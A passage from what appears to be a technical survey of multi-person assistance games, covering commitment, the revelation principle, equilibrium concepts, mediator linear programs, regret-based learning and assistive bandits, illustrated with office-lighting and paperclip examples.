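The advantage of commitment also shrinks in larger groups. Each person has less influence, so people exaggerate more to a strategic assistant, but a committed planner also has to cap each person more tightly. With six people, the best cap is 1/22, and the capped sum's extra loss is only about 5 per cent lower than the strategic assistant's. Kawamura's most informative equilibrium approaches the two-message equilibrium as the group grows, with its outermost cuts at 0.477 and 0.523 for six people.

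### The price of keeping to the rule

Suppose Ann and Bea both want 0.6 and say so. The capped sum gives 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. The assistant must choose 0.7 even though it knows that both would prefer 0.6. If it chose 0.6, people would learn that it averages their reports, and they would start exaggerating again.

In two cases out of nine, the capped sum gives a setting that is above both ideal points or below both, so Ann, Bea and the assistant would all agree to change it. The median rule never does this, because its setting always lies between the two ideal points. The assistant may still prefer a different setting (for reports of 0.6 and 0.9, it would prefer 0.75 to 0.6), but any change would make Ann or Bea worse off, and she could be expected to object.

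The capped sum also relies on what people believe about each other. If Ann wants 0.6 and knows that Bea will report 0.7, she can get exactly 0.6 by reporting 0.433. The two-message equilibrium has a similar weakness. If Ann wants 0.55 and knows that Bea will say "above", she does better by saying "below". Of the rules in the table that use the reports, only the median rule gives people no reason to change their own report when they know the other's, but its extra loss is larger than the capped sum's.

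### The revelation principle

A modeller looking for the best committed rule has an enormous number to choose from, since the assistant could ask people anything, in any order. The *revelation principle* reduces the number she needs to consider. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, states it using a trustworthy mediator to whom each person speaks in confidence. The mediator could reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any institution with a plan under which everyone does best to report her private information truthfully and follow the mediator's recommendations.

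The proof constructs a mediator that collects everyone's true information, works out what each person would have said in the original institution, including any lies, and recommends the result that would have followed. Anyone who gained by lying to this mediator would also have gained by changing her strategy in the original institution, which contradicts the assumption that the institution was in equilibrium.

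Suppose the office lights have two sliders that run from 1/6 to 5/6, and the assistant commits to the average of their positions. Each person sets their slider twice as far from 1/2 as their ideal point, or at the end of the slider if that is closer. If the assistant instead asks for the ideal points and does this doubling and capping itself, everyone tells the truth and the settings stay the same. The assistant's rule is then the capped sum.

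A designer who can commit to a rule needs to consider only direct questions with truthful answers. The designer can then write truthfulness as a set of inequalities and look for the best rule that satisfies them.

An example from Myerson also shows what the commitment involves. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, with all four combinations equally likely. A natural plan is to trade whenever the buyer values it more, at the price halfway between the two values. But a seller who values it at $0 can expect $30 by admitting this and $45 by claiming $80. Call a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100 eager. Among plans that treat buyer and seller alike and keep both truthful, the one with the most trade calls off one in six of the trades in which exactly one of them is eager. In those cases the mediator knows of a price that both would accept, and must refuse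 to arrange the sale. If people expected the mediator to arrange it anyway, an eager seller would again gain by lying, expecting $40 instead of the $35 from telling the truth.

### Why it can fail without commitment

If people answer truthfully, the assistant learns their exact preferences. A committed planner can promise not to use some of that information, but a strategic assistant will use all of it, and people who foresee this have a reason not to tell the truth. In the lights example, the equilibrium with cuts at 0.414 and 0.586 holds only because the assistant never learns where in an interval someone's ideal point lies. If Ann reported her exact ideal point, the assistant would act on it, and she would go back to exaggerating.

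Part of the revelation principle still holds when only one person has private information. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that a designer with limited commitment can ask her directly for her type and make the truth one of her best answers. But she may have to mix true and false answers so that the designer stays unsure of her type.

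Bester and Strausz (2000), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, found that direct questions may no longer be enough with more people. Evans and Reiche (2007), in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, set out the counterexample. A decision-maker chooses a number y after hearing from Ann, who is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. Everyone loses the squared distance between y and the number they want, and Bea's loss counts ten times.

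| | Decision-maker wants | Ann wants | Bea wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is type 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ann is type 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

If Ann has two messages, one for each type, she can only reveal her type or reveal nothing. If she reveals it, the decision-maker chooses 0 or 2 and loses nothing, while Bea loses 10. If she reveals nothing, the decision-maker chooses 1 and loses 1, while Bea loses nothing. Ann loses 0.25 in both cases.

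A third message, "I'd rather not say", makes a compromise possible. The decision-maker chooses 1 when it hears this message. Ann is then indifferent between naming her type and declining to, so she can do each half the time. On average the decision-maker loses 0.5 and Bea loses 5. Each two-message equilibrium is worse than this for at least one of them.

In this example, the decision-maker isn't maximising Ann's and Bea's welfare, and only Ann has a secret. Evans and Reiche show that when only one person is informed, payments agreed in advance restore the principle. Bea could pay the decision-maker to accept an equilibrium in which Ann reveals nothing. But when two people both have private information, as in an assistance game, they construct a case in which payments can't restore it. In that case, the second person tells the truth only if the decision-maker sometimes takes actions that it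 would choose only when unsure about the first person. The first person must therefore sometimes be vague, and a separate message for vagueness achieves this with less loss than lying does.

If the assistant is strategic, a model that only lets each person report what she wants may give her too few options. Other options, such as "no comment", can matter even when each person knows exactly what she wants.

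### Limiting what the assistant learns

If the assistant learns too much, a designer can put a device between it and the humans. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, study a designer who can bind himself for the current period but not for later ones, and who faces one person with lasting private information. She reports to a device, which produces an outcome for the period and a public signal. They prove that the designer loses nothing by considering only devices to which she reports her true type and whose signal is a belief about that type. The device therefore controls both the current outcome and how much the designer knows when he next chooses. Doval and Skreta keep the usual constraints that she must be willing to take part and to tell the truth, and add that the designer's later choices must be best for him given that belief.

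In the office, such a device could take Ann's exact ideal point and pass on only the interval it falls in. Ann could do no better than to answer truthfully, and the assistant could respond freely to the interval. *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026) uses the same idea for a seller who can't commit to how hard she will work with the buyer after the sale. There, a trustworthy mediator runs the auction and issues the public signals. Both cases still require commitment, since people must trust the device or mediator not to pass on more than it should. But a device that discards information may be easier to inspect than an assistant that promises not to use it.

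Another response is to let people decide for themselves. If a central decision-maker can commit, centralising never does worse, because it can promise to copy whatever the others would have done. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that this guarantee fails without commitment. In its model, two division managers each know their local conditions, and a headquarters wants to maximise total profit. As it becomes more important for the divisions to act alike, headquarters gives less weight to local conditions, so the managers exaggerate more. When the managers decide separately, the same need to act alike makes them listen to each other. Decentralisation can then win even when coordination is very important, if the managers' interests are aligned enough. A well-meaning strategic assistant could likewise do worse than two colleagues who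 settle the matter between themselves.

A strategic assistant might also do better by asking in stages. Kawamura cites a procedure by Carrasco and Fuchs that reaches the optimal outcome over several rounds in a similar two-person model. A decision-maker can carry out this procedure without committing to a rule in advance.

### When the humans commit

So far only the assistant has been able to commit. In the lights example, it would be even better if Ann and Bea could. Suppose that before she knows what she will want on a given day, Ann can install a sensor that reports it, and that she can't override the sensor later. Let V₁ be the variance of the assistant's estimate of her ideal point, which is 0 if it learns nothing and 1/12 if it learns everything, and let V₂ be the same for Bea. Ann's expected loss with a strategic assistant is

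1/12 + V₂/4 − 3V₁/4.

Whatever Bea does, Ann does best by maximizing V₁, so she chooses a fully accurate sensor. Bea does the same, and both reach the full-information loss of 1/24. The problem returns only if Ann can adjust the reading after she learns that today she wants 0.7.

Myerson showed in 1982 that when several principals each commit to a mechanism for their own agent, the game between the principals may have no equilibrium. Roberson (2026) goes through Myerson's example in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*. Each of two principals has one agent, who is type A or B with equal probability and reports a type. The principal's mechanism then picks action A, B or C.

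A principal gets 6 if the action matches the agent's true type, 5 for C and 0 for a mismatch. An agent gets 1 for a match and 0 for C. A mismatch gives the first principal's agent 2 if the other principal picks A or B, and gives the second principal's agent 2 if the other principal picks C. Otherwise a mismatch gives the agent 1. A principal who matches actions to reports therefore gets truthful reports only if the other principal's choices keep the agent's reward for a mismatch at 1.

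The principals' choices then cycle. If the second always picks C, the first can safely match actions to reports. Since the first now never picks C, the second can do the same. But then the first principal's agent gains by lying, so the first switches to C, which forces the second back to C. This happens because the mechanisms available to one principal depend on what the other does, and a tiny change in one principal's mechanism can suddenly make the other's unworkable.

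Myerson proposed a weaker solution, the *quasi-equilibrium*, in which a principal may pass up a profitable change of mechanism if a slight move by the other principal could make the new mechanism unworkable. Roberson keeps the principals' choices fully optimal and instead tolerates agents who could gain a little by lying. He proves that, under broad conditions, an equilibrium exists for any tolerance above zero. With a tolerance of 0.1 in Myerson's example, the first principal can match actions to reports half the time and the second a fifth of the time, with C otherwise. Each agent could then gain exactly 0.1 by lying. Roberson also finds a class of contests between one-agent teams in which an equilibrium exists even when the tolerance is zero.

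Unlike the assistant in an assistance game, these agents have desires of their own. The circle would therefore not arise between people whose personal assistants faithfully report what they know. It could arise if the assistants were imperfectly aligned, or if each "agent" were a human employee.

Bernheim and Whinston (1986) study a setting closer to a shared assistant, in which several principals offer incentives to the same agent. Together, the principals always get the agent's chosen action at the lowest possible cost, but that action is efficient only if they could have obtained the ideal action at the ideal cost by acting together. An assistant that already maximises W needs no payment, so people who wanted to make binding commitments to it would have to use other means, such as standing instructions they can't revise.

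### Which model fits a real assistant

The best argument for the committed planner is that people usually use an assistant after its developer has finished training it. Between updates, the same input produces the same distribution of responses. Users can respond directly to the assistant's rules if the developer publishes them, and can otherwise learn from experience what works. Dimitrakakis and colleagues justify their leader–follower model this way. They assume only that the human adapts until she reaches a best response, not that she is a planner.

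But an assistant with a fixed program is still a strategic player rather than a committed planner if the program infers what people want and then does whatever is best for them. Commitment may also bring little benefit if the developer fixed the rule without considering how people would respond. For example, an assistant committed to averaging Ann's and Bea's reports on the full scale from 0 to 1 has an extra loss of 1/96, which is no better than asking each of them a yes-or-no question. The gain in the table comes from choosing a rule that accounts for people's exaggeration, which ordinary training on recorded behaviour doesn't do.

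Continual updating favours the strategic model. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Fickinger and colleagues discuss, learned from its users' posts on Twitter in 2016. In less than 24 hours, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it. The users knew that they were shaping the system, and Microsoft did not stick to its original learning rule. Most developers are more careful now, but a company that retrains its assistant on users' conversations is still in the position of Doval and Skreta's designer. It can commit to how the current version behaves, but it can't credibly commit to how it will use the data in the next one. Users who expect to use the next version therefore have a reason to consider what their behaviour will teach it.

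A developer's promise is also hardest to keep when everyone affected would like it broken, as with the two people who both want 0.6 and get 0.7. Kawamura considers the no-commitment model most relevant where binding contracts are unavailable and the decision-maker isn't strongly concerned about its reputation. A company that serves millions of people has a reputation to protect, which may be enough to make it keep to a simple public rule. Reputation seems less likely to keep an assistant to a rule whose purpose most users wouldn't recognise, especially if the assistant can see in each case that another action would be better for them.

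A modeller who can't tell whether the assistant commits to a rule or responds as a player can look for rules that need no commitment. With the yes-or-no question, the announced settings of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 are also the ones a strategic assistant would choose, so it has no reason to depart from them. Kawamura shows that a question with the cut at 1/2 still works for any number of people in a symmetric model where nobody knows how the group's ideal points are centred or spread, although the assistant must then adjust the settings to the answers. In the office with two people, using this robust rule forgoes a quarter of the gain from full information.

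## Choosing an equilibrium concept and computing a solution

The modeller needs an equilibrium concept to predict how people will act, whether or not the assistant commits to a rule. The usual concepts differ in their assumptions about what people know and who, if anyone, makes a binding commitment.

| Concept | What people need to know | Who commits | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategies | their own θᵢ and the assistant's rule | the assistant | people know little about each other, or the modeller can't tell what they know |
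| Bayesian Nash | the prior P₀ and everyone's policies | nobody, or the assistant | everyone acts once, at the same time |
| Perfect Bayesian | the same, plus what to believe after every possible history | nobody | people and assistant act in turn and learn from each other |
| Markov perfect | the current state, including everyone's rewards | nobody | rewards are common knowledge |
| Communication equilibrium | the prior P₀ and the mediator's plan | the mediator | the assistant can consult each person privately before she acts |

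A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's policy may depend on her private information. It requires only that no player could gain by changing policy before the game starts, so it allows threats that a player would never want to carry out. In the office with the shared lights, suppose the assistant chooses 1/2 if both people ask for 1/2, and otherwise tosses a coin to turn the lights either off or fully up. The coin toss lowers everyone's expected payoff by 1/4 compared with a setting of 1/2, so both people ask for 1/2 and the assistant never tosses the coin. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, although the assistant learns nothing from the requests.

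A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* rules out the assistant's threat to toss a coin after an unexpected request. Each player's policy must be the best one from every point in the game onwards, given the player's beliefs at that point, and those beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. No belief would make the coin toss the assistant's best action, because some setting between the two possible outcomes always has a lower expected loss, so the threat works only if the assistant has committed to it.

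In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, policies depend only on the current state. This makes them simple but excludes behaviour that relies on memory, such as two people cooperating because each would punish the other for stopping. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, show that finite games in which everyone sees the state always have a Markov perfect equilibrium, but that other equilibria may yield payoffs that no Markov perfect equilibrium can.

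### Working backwards through the common belief

In an assistance game, people's rewards are private, so the common belief has to take the place of that part of the state, and each player chooses her own prescription. Nayyar and colleagues, in their paper on stochastic games, solve games of this kind backwards from the last step. For each possible common belief, they look for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of a one-step game whose payoffs include the value of continuing from the next belief. Together, these solutions form a Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

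The method requires that the common belief after any public history not depend on which policies the players have used. This holds, for example, if all players share their private observations one step later, or if each person's private circumstances change at every step in a way that depends only on public information. In both cases, by the time a player could infer anything from another player's action, the information behind that action is either public or out of date.

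An assistance game violates this condition even with one human, because θ stays the same and nobody announces it. Suppose the assistant in the paperclip game sees two staples. Its belief about θ is uniform on [0, 0.5) if the human gives expert demonstrations and on [0, 41/92) if she is teaching, even though the public history is the same. Giving people new preferences every day wouldn't restore the condition if the assistant still acted each afternoon on what they did that morning. The condition excludes any inference that depends on a person's policy, and an assistant needs such an inference to learn what someone wants from her choices.

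### Solving a game with signalling

The model in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) allows this kind of inference, which game theorists call *signalling*. An assistance game fits the model as follows.

| Their model | An assistance game |
|---|---|
| public state | the world state s |
| each player's private state | θᵢ, which never changes (the assistant has none) |
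| public observations of the private states | none, apart from people's actions |
| each player's payoff | Rᵢ for human i and W for the assistant |

The θᵢ must be independent, and the game must end after a known number of steps. Payoffs may vary with time, so a discount factor is allowed.

Let πᵢ be the common belief about human i, and let hᵢ(a | θ) be the probability that her prescription gives to action a when her parameter is θ. Once everyone has seen her action aᵢ, the new belief is

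π′ᵢ(θ) = πᵢ(θ)hᵢ(aᵢ | θ) / Σ πᵢ(t)hᵢ(aᵢ | t), summed over her possible parameters t.

If her prescription never leads to aᵢ, the denominator is zero and Bayes' rule is undefined. The modeller may then choose any belief that the prior doesn't rule out, and the simplest choice is the prior itself.

Now take a state s and a common belief π. The modeller looks for prescriptions under which every action that human i might take maximises

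E[Rᵢ(s, a; θᵢ) + γVᵢ(s′, π′; θᵢ)],

where a is the list of everyone's actions and Vᵢ is her expected reward from the next step onwards, which is zero after the last step. The same must hold for the assistant, with W in place of Rᵢ. The problem is circular, because the new belief π′ depends on the prescriptions and the best prescriptions depend on π′. A solution is a *fixed point*, a set of prescriptions that are still best once everyone interprets actions in the light of them. If Ann departs from her prescription, the others still update as though she had followed it, so her calculation includes whatever she could gain by misleading them.

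In the one-human paperclip game, suppose the modeller guesses that the human gives expert demonstrations, with a cut-off of 0.5. The human's best cut-off for staples is then 41/92, so the guess is not an equilibrium. If the modeller instead guesses cut-offs of 41/92 for staples and 51/92 for paperclips, the human's best cut-offs match the guess, so it is an equilibrium.

Vasal and colleagues compute closely related equilibria in the same way. *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (2018) extends the approach to private states that depend on each other. It states that with methods like this, computation grows linearly with the length of the game instead of doubly exponentially. For games with no fixed end, *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos,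 2016) replaces the backward steps with a single fixed-point equation.

The modeller still has to solve the problem for every possible belief. With two humans who each have two possible parameters, a belief consists of two numbers, and a grid in steps of 0.01 has about ten thousand points. Ten humans with ten possible parameters each require 90 numbers, which is far too many for a grid.

### Whether a solution exists

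Ouyang and colleagues' existence proof covers only games in which nobody's actions affect the private states and nobody's private state matters to her own payoff. In their proof, everyone ignores her private information when acting, so nobody can learn anything from anyone else. The same construction also works for the office lights, where messages don't directly affect payoffs. If people's messages are random, the assistant ignores them, and people then have no reason to make them informative. The construction fails when actions bring direct rewards. If the assistant in the paperclip game ignored demonstrations, people would make their favourite items, and the assistant would then do better to pay attention.

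The usual existence proofs for the general case need payoffs that change smoothly as policies change. But payoffs can jump in the paperclip game, where a human with a θ of 0.9 gets a batch worth 50 to her if the mean of the assistant's belief is just below 5/9, and one worth 81 if it is just above. Ouyang and colleagues found similar jumps in their example of two transmitters that share a channel, but still conjectured that a solution always exists.

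The conjecture is false. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) gave a counterexample, and Tang and colleagues later gave a very small one. A hidden number is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and only Alice sees it. She multiplies it by +1 or −1 and gets a bonus c < 1/3 for choosing +1. Bob sees her choice but not the number, and says "up" or "down". Alice also gets 2 if the product is +1 and Bob says "up", 1 if it is −1 and he says "down", and nothing otherwise, and Bob loses whatever she gains in total.

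In the only equilibrium, Alice makes the product +1 a third of the time, whichever number she saw. Bob therefore assigns probability 1/3 to +1 after either choice, and both answers give him an expected loss of 2/3. But to offset her bonus, he has to say "up" with probability 1/3 + c if she chose −1 and 1/3 − c if she chose +1. If he responded to both choices the same way, she would no longer be willing to mix as the equilibrium requires. A policy based on the common belief can't respond differently to the two choices, because the belief is the same after both.

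This game also belongs to the class for which *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* claims to prove existence, so that theorem can't be right as stated. The proof wrongly assumes that the policies that treat equal beliefs alike form a closed set, meaning that the limit of a sequence of such policies is another one. Bob can respond differently to Alice's two choices while the difference between his beliefs after them shrinks to zero, so in the limit he responds differently even though his beliefs are equal.

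The example doesn't show that an assistance game can lack a belief-based equilibrium, because Alice and Bob are opponents and her action changes the hidden number, whereas θ is fixed in an assistance game. It does mean that a modeller can't assume one exists. The backward method is still worth trying, since any solution it finds is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. If it finds none, the modeller can add the last action to the public state. This is enough in Alice and Bob's game, because Bob can then respond directly to her choice. Keeping the entire public history always works in a finite game, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

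### When there are several equilibria

A game can also have too many equilibria. If the one-step problem has two solutions, the backward method can produce two equilibria of the whole game, and there may be more that it can't find. *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) studies games with linear dynamics, normally distributed noise and quadratic costs, again without signalling. Under certain conditions, exactly one equilibrium is based on the common belief, but the paper gives an example that also has other Nash equilibria.

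If players follow different equilibria, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium, as Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*. In the one-human paperclip game, the expected total is about 69.3 when both players use the natural code and about 68.3 when both use the reversed code. If the human uses the natural code and the assistant expects the reversed one, the total is 24.8, which is less than the roughly 51.5 they would get if the assistant ignored the human.

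In the office example, an assistant can be wrong about whether people's answers are informative. Suppose it asks each of the two people whether her ideal point is above or below 1/2. The table gives the extra loss per person.

| | People answer truthfully | People answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows the answers | 1/96 | 7/96 |
| The assistant ignores the answers | 4/96 | 4/96 |

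In one equilibrium the principals answer truthfully and the assistant follows their answers, and in another they answer at random and the assistant ignores them. An assistant that thinks the two kinds of answering equally likely has an expected loss of 4/96 whether it follows the answers or ignores them. Moving the lights half as far from 1/2 as truthful answers would justify reduces the expected loss to 3.25/96.

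Several humans may also disagree about which equilibrium to play. In the earlier case, Ann and Bea share a θ of 0.49, and either could make a mixed pair to inform the assistant. In one equilibrium Ann makes the pair and gets 51 while Bea gets 51.02, and in another they swap roles. If each leaves it to the other, the assistant makes ninety staples and both get 46.92.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a convention of always playing the equilibrium with the highest welfare, which makes a mismatch less likely. The convention settles the choice of code in the one-human game but doesn't determine whether Ann or Bea should teach, since total welfare is the same either way. An assistant that can speak to them beforehand can ask one of them to teach. She has no reason to refuse if she expects the other to give an expert demonstration.

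When the assistant can't speak to the humans, it has to estimate what they actually do, and a cautious guess is harder to find than in the one-human game. Milli and Dragan's proof that a literal assistant is the safer choice relies on the human departing from expert demonstration only to raise the shared payoff. This may not hold with several humans, because Ann's departures may lower W. The assistant doesn't have to guess if it uses a rule that gives each person a dominant strategy, such as the median rule for the office lights.

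### Linear programs for an assistant that commits

An assistant that commits to a plan and consults people privately can act as Myerson's mediator. In a *communication equilibrium*, players can lie to the mediator or ignore its advice, but none can gain by doing so. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, show how to find the best such equilibrium for any objective the mediator has, including W.

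By the revelation principle, the modeller can assume that everyone tells the truth and follows the advice. Call this behaviour d. The mediator's plan μ then solves the following problem:

maximise u₀(μ, d), subject to uᵢ(μ, xᵢ, d₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(μ, d) for every person i and every other policy xᵢ.

Here u₀ is the mediator's expected payoff, uᵢ is person i's, and d₋ᵢ means that everyone except i behaves honestly and obediently. Since d is fixed, these payoffs are linear in the plan's probabilities, so the problem is a *linear program*, which standard software solves efficiently. The objective assigns a number to each complete course of the game, so W can be the minimum of people's total rewards as well as the sum.

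Suppose Ann and Bea tell the assistant their tastes instead of making items. Each has a θ of 0.1, 0.52 or 0.9, independently and with equal probability, and the assistant maximises the sum of their payoffs. If it believed them, it would apply the usual cut-offs of 4/9 and 5/9 to the average θ. Someone with a θ of 0.52 would then expect a payoff of 47.87 from claiming 0.9 and 46.67 from telling the truth, mainly because lying stops the assistant from making ninety staples when her colleague wants them.

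The linear program has 27 variables, one for each pair of reports and each batch, and 12 constraints that ensure no one gains by lying. Its solution differs from the plan above only when one person reports 0.9 and the other 0.1, in which case the assistant makes ninety staples with probability 9/17 and otherwise the mixed batch. This deters the lie because someone with a θ of 0.52 likes staples least of the three batches. The expected reward per person is 62.08, compared with 62.67 if the assistant knew everyone's tastes and 59.62 if it believed people who lie in this way. As with the capped sum, keeping to the plan sometimes lowers the reward. When the assistant makes staples to deter lying, the two people get 90 between them instead of the 100 they would get from the mixed batch.

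The size of the program is at most proportional to the product of the number of people, the number of positions in the *game tree* (the diagram of every possible course of play), and the number of sequences of choices the players can make. The computing time is therefore polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree may be enormous. If two humans and an assistant each have three actions at each step, ten steps can unfold in about 2 × 10¹⁴ ways, before counting the possible values of θ.

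The problem is harder for *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator gives advice but can't use what one player has told it when advising another. Finding the best one is NP-hard, which Zhang and Sandholm attribute to the mediator's lack of memory. Planning is easier for an assistant that remembers everything it hears, and easier still if people can withhold information but not falsify it, as when a colleague decides whether to share her calendar. The program's size is then almost proportional to the tree's, and more plans are possible because people have fewer ways to cheat.

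For larger games, Zhang and colleagues turn the linear program into a contest between two players. One chooses the mediator's plan, and the other looks for people who could gain by departing from it. Any such gain is multiplied by a penalty and counted against the plan. If the penalty is large enough, the best plan in this contest is also the best equilibrium. Ordinary learning algorithms for two-player contests can then find it, with an error that shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) after T rounds, or T^(−1/2) with a more refined algorithm. On 23 benchmark games, the method was typically more than ten times as fast as earlier linear-programming methods. Zhang and colleagues also combined it with deep reinforcement learning to design an optimal multi-stage auction.

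### Learning from repeated play

All of these methods assume that the modeller can write down the prior and everyone's rewards as functions of θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let the assistant learn from T rounds of the same one-human game, in which the human's θ may change from one round to the next. Unlike the assistant in the original model, this one sees the reward after every round. The researchers measure success by *assistance regret*,

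α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward earned),

with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

The human runs a planning algorithm on the preferences she has had so far, which returns a policy for each player, and she follows hers. The assistant keeps a separate learning algorithm for each action she might take, and after every round it updates only the one for the action it has just seen. The regret is then at most that of the planning algorithm plus the regret the assistant adds while adapting to changes in the plan. The plan changes about √T times in T rounds, and adapting to p changes adds regret of order √(pT). The total is therefore of order T^(3/4), leaving out logarithms and the numbers of actions. At this rate, halving the average regret per round takes sixteen times as many rounds.

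If the human and the assistant agree in advance on a code in which sequences of her actions stand for assistant policies, she can tell the assistant about each change of plan. Regret over T rounds then falls to order T^(1/2), so halving the average regret per round takes only four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, except by logarithmic factors.

The factor of 1 − 1/e comes from the *maximum coverage* problem. A human with k actions can get at most k different replies from the assistant, so the task is to choose the k replies that satisfy as many preferences as possible. Guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the maximum is NP-hard.

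The guarantees also assume that the preferences don't depend on earlier rounds, so they don't cover preferences that shift in response to the assistant. If an opponent could choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, the regret would grow in proportion to T. With three possible preferences and two human actions, the opponent could force an average regret of at least a sixth of a point per round, where a correct reply is worth one point.

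Several steps rely on the common payoff. The search over assistant policies treats each policy as a menu of human actions and replies, from which the human picks the pair with the highest shared reward. Adding a pair therefore never lowers the reward, and it helps less the more pairs the menu already has. These diminishing returns make 63 per cent achievable in reasonable time. This pattern can fail with several self-interested humans. When Ann made staples to get the mixed batch, Bea lost far more than Ann gained, so the total would have been higher without that option on the menu.

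The human's half of the method and the benchmark also depend on a common payoff. Without one, several people may not follow the best joint plan, as in the two-person paperclip game.

The assistant's half doesn't use anyone's motives, so it could in principle serve a group and learn from W instead of the shared reward. It would need one learning algorithm for every combination of human actions, or 59,049 for ten people with three actions each. Its guarantee compares the assistant's replies only with other replies to what people actually did, so it doesn't show whether a different rule would have led them to act more honestly.

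It does not help if everyone learns, either. When all the players in a general-sum game use algorithms of this type, their average play approaches some form of correlated equilibrium, but Zhang and colleagues note that little is known about the properties of that equilibrium.

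## Inferring several people's rewards from the arms they pull

In the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the assistant sees a reward after every round. More often, an assistant sees only people's choices and must infer from them what would be best for the group. The simplest model of this problem is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, in which a player repeatedly picks one of M options, or *arms*. Each pull gives the player that arm's reward and changes nothing else, so only the player's knowledge carries over between rounds.

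In their July 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues adapt the bandit to a group. Each human knows her own reward for every arm, and these rewards never vary. In each round the assistant either lets one human pull an arm or pulls one itself. It sees which arm she pulls but not what anyone gets from it. Each person's rewards add up to 1, so an arm's average reward is

w_a = (R₁(a) + … + R_N(a))/N.

The assistant tries to minimise its *regret*, the sum over all rounds of w* − w_a, where w* is the highest average reward of any arm and w_a is the average reward of the arm pulled in that round.

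If the assistant could see w_a after each pull, it could try every arm once and then keep pulling the best one. It can't, so it has to let people pull and learn from their choices. But people choose for themselves rather than for the group, so the assistant should take over once it has learned what it needs.

### One human who is still learning

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a version with one human who doesn't yet know her own rewards. In each round she suggests an arm, the assistant pulls that arm or another, and she sees the reward. The assistant sees only her suggestions.

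If she did know her rewards, the assistant could simply pull the arm she has suggested most often, even if many of her suggestions were mistakes. Chan and colleagues prove that if the best arm is always her most likely suggestion, this strategy's total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. For someone who values three arms at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and suggests them about 71, 26 and 4 per cent of the time, the limit is about 3.2. For a player who has to learn from noisy rewards, there is no such limit, because regret must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

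The same rule can fail forever when the person is still learning which arm is better. Suppose she knows that one arm always pays 0.5, while a new arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. She tries the new arm once, then always suggests the arm with the better average so far. If the new arm pays nothing on that first try, which happens 30 per cent of the time, she goes back to the familiar one. An assistant that copies her most frequent suggestion, or her latest one in a tie, then keeps pulling the familiar arm too. Neither of them learns that the new arm is better, and they lose an average of 0.2 a round.

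The assistant can fix this by exploring on her behalf. It keeps pulling every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. Her average for each arm then approaches the arm's true value. Average regret falls to zero as long as she suggests the arm with the best average more often than any other.

A person who learns badly alone can do very well with an assistant. Someone who plays *win-stay, lose-shift* suggests the last arm again if its reward was 1 and a random different arm if it was 0. Alone, she keeps abandoning good arms after a single bad result. But the assistant can infer the last reward exactly from her suggestion, so it can run the best bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, such a pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

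The assistant does need to know how she learns. One simulated learner usually picked the arm that had done best so far and sometimes picked a random one. Her total reward rose by 2.13 when the assistant had been trained on the right model of how she learns, and fell by 3.95 when it had been trained to expect a person who already knew her own rewards. Chan and colleagues used only simulated humans, so their results don't show which of these models comes closest to real people.

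In another version, the assistant had to either pull an arm itself or let the person pull one, as in the group game. It learned to pull arms at random first so that she could see their rewards, then to watch her choose, and finally to take over. When it assumed that she already knew her rewards, it skipped the random pulls.

### What an observer can learn from a learner

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a learner's reward function an observer can recover. It considers two kinds of learner. One is a *no-regret* learner, whose average regret falls to zero, whatever method she uses. An observer can do almost as well as this learner by always predicting that her last action is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than hers.

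In general, the observer can't learn more than that. Someone who picks the same arm every time might value it at 1 and the rest at nothing, or might value all the arms equally. Both sets of rewards add up to 1, and the observer can't distinguish them, however long they watch.

The other kind of learner picks each arm with probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is her current estimate of its reward and β is the noise parameter, so her mistakes are informative. If her estimates converge to the truth, the observer can recover all her rewards from how often she picks each arm. For a typical rate of learning, the observer's total error grows at about the square root of the number of rounds, so the average error per round approaches zero.

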